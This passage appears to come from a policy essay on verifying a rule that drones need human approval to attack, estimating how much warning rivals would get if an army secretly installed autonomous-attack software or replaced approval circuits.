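The warning would be longer if the army wanted to practise first. Soldiers may not trust a drone they have never seen attack on its own, and commanders have to learn where it is safe to release thousands of them. An army that installed the forbidden software in March, trained with it and attacked in September would give its rivals up to six months' warning. If it had already practised in simulators or during the lawful trials, it could install the software the night before the attack.

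Building the approval requirement into a physical circuit would lengthen the last step, but only to ten days in the earlier example. The supply of replacement circuits would be a more reliable limit. If monitored factories could make only 100 a day, replacing 20,000 would take 200 days, just over the six months needed. But if 5,000 altered drones were enough to make a difference in battle, the warning would fall to 50 days, and an army with a hidden stock of circuits would give none.

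Without such a limit, a rival has to prepare while its neighbour is still complying with the weapon rule. It could buy guns, nets and interceptors that work against a drone whether or not a person approves the attack. This is sensible, but it defeats much of the rule's purpose, since each side would be arming against a violation that may never come.
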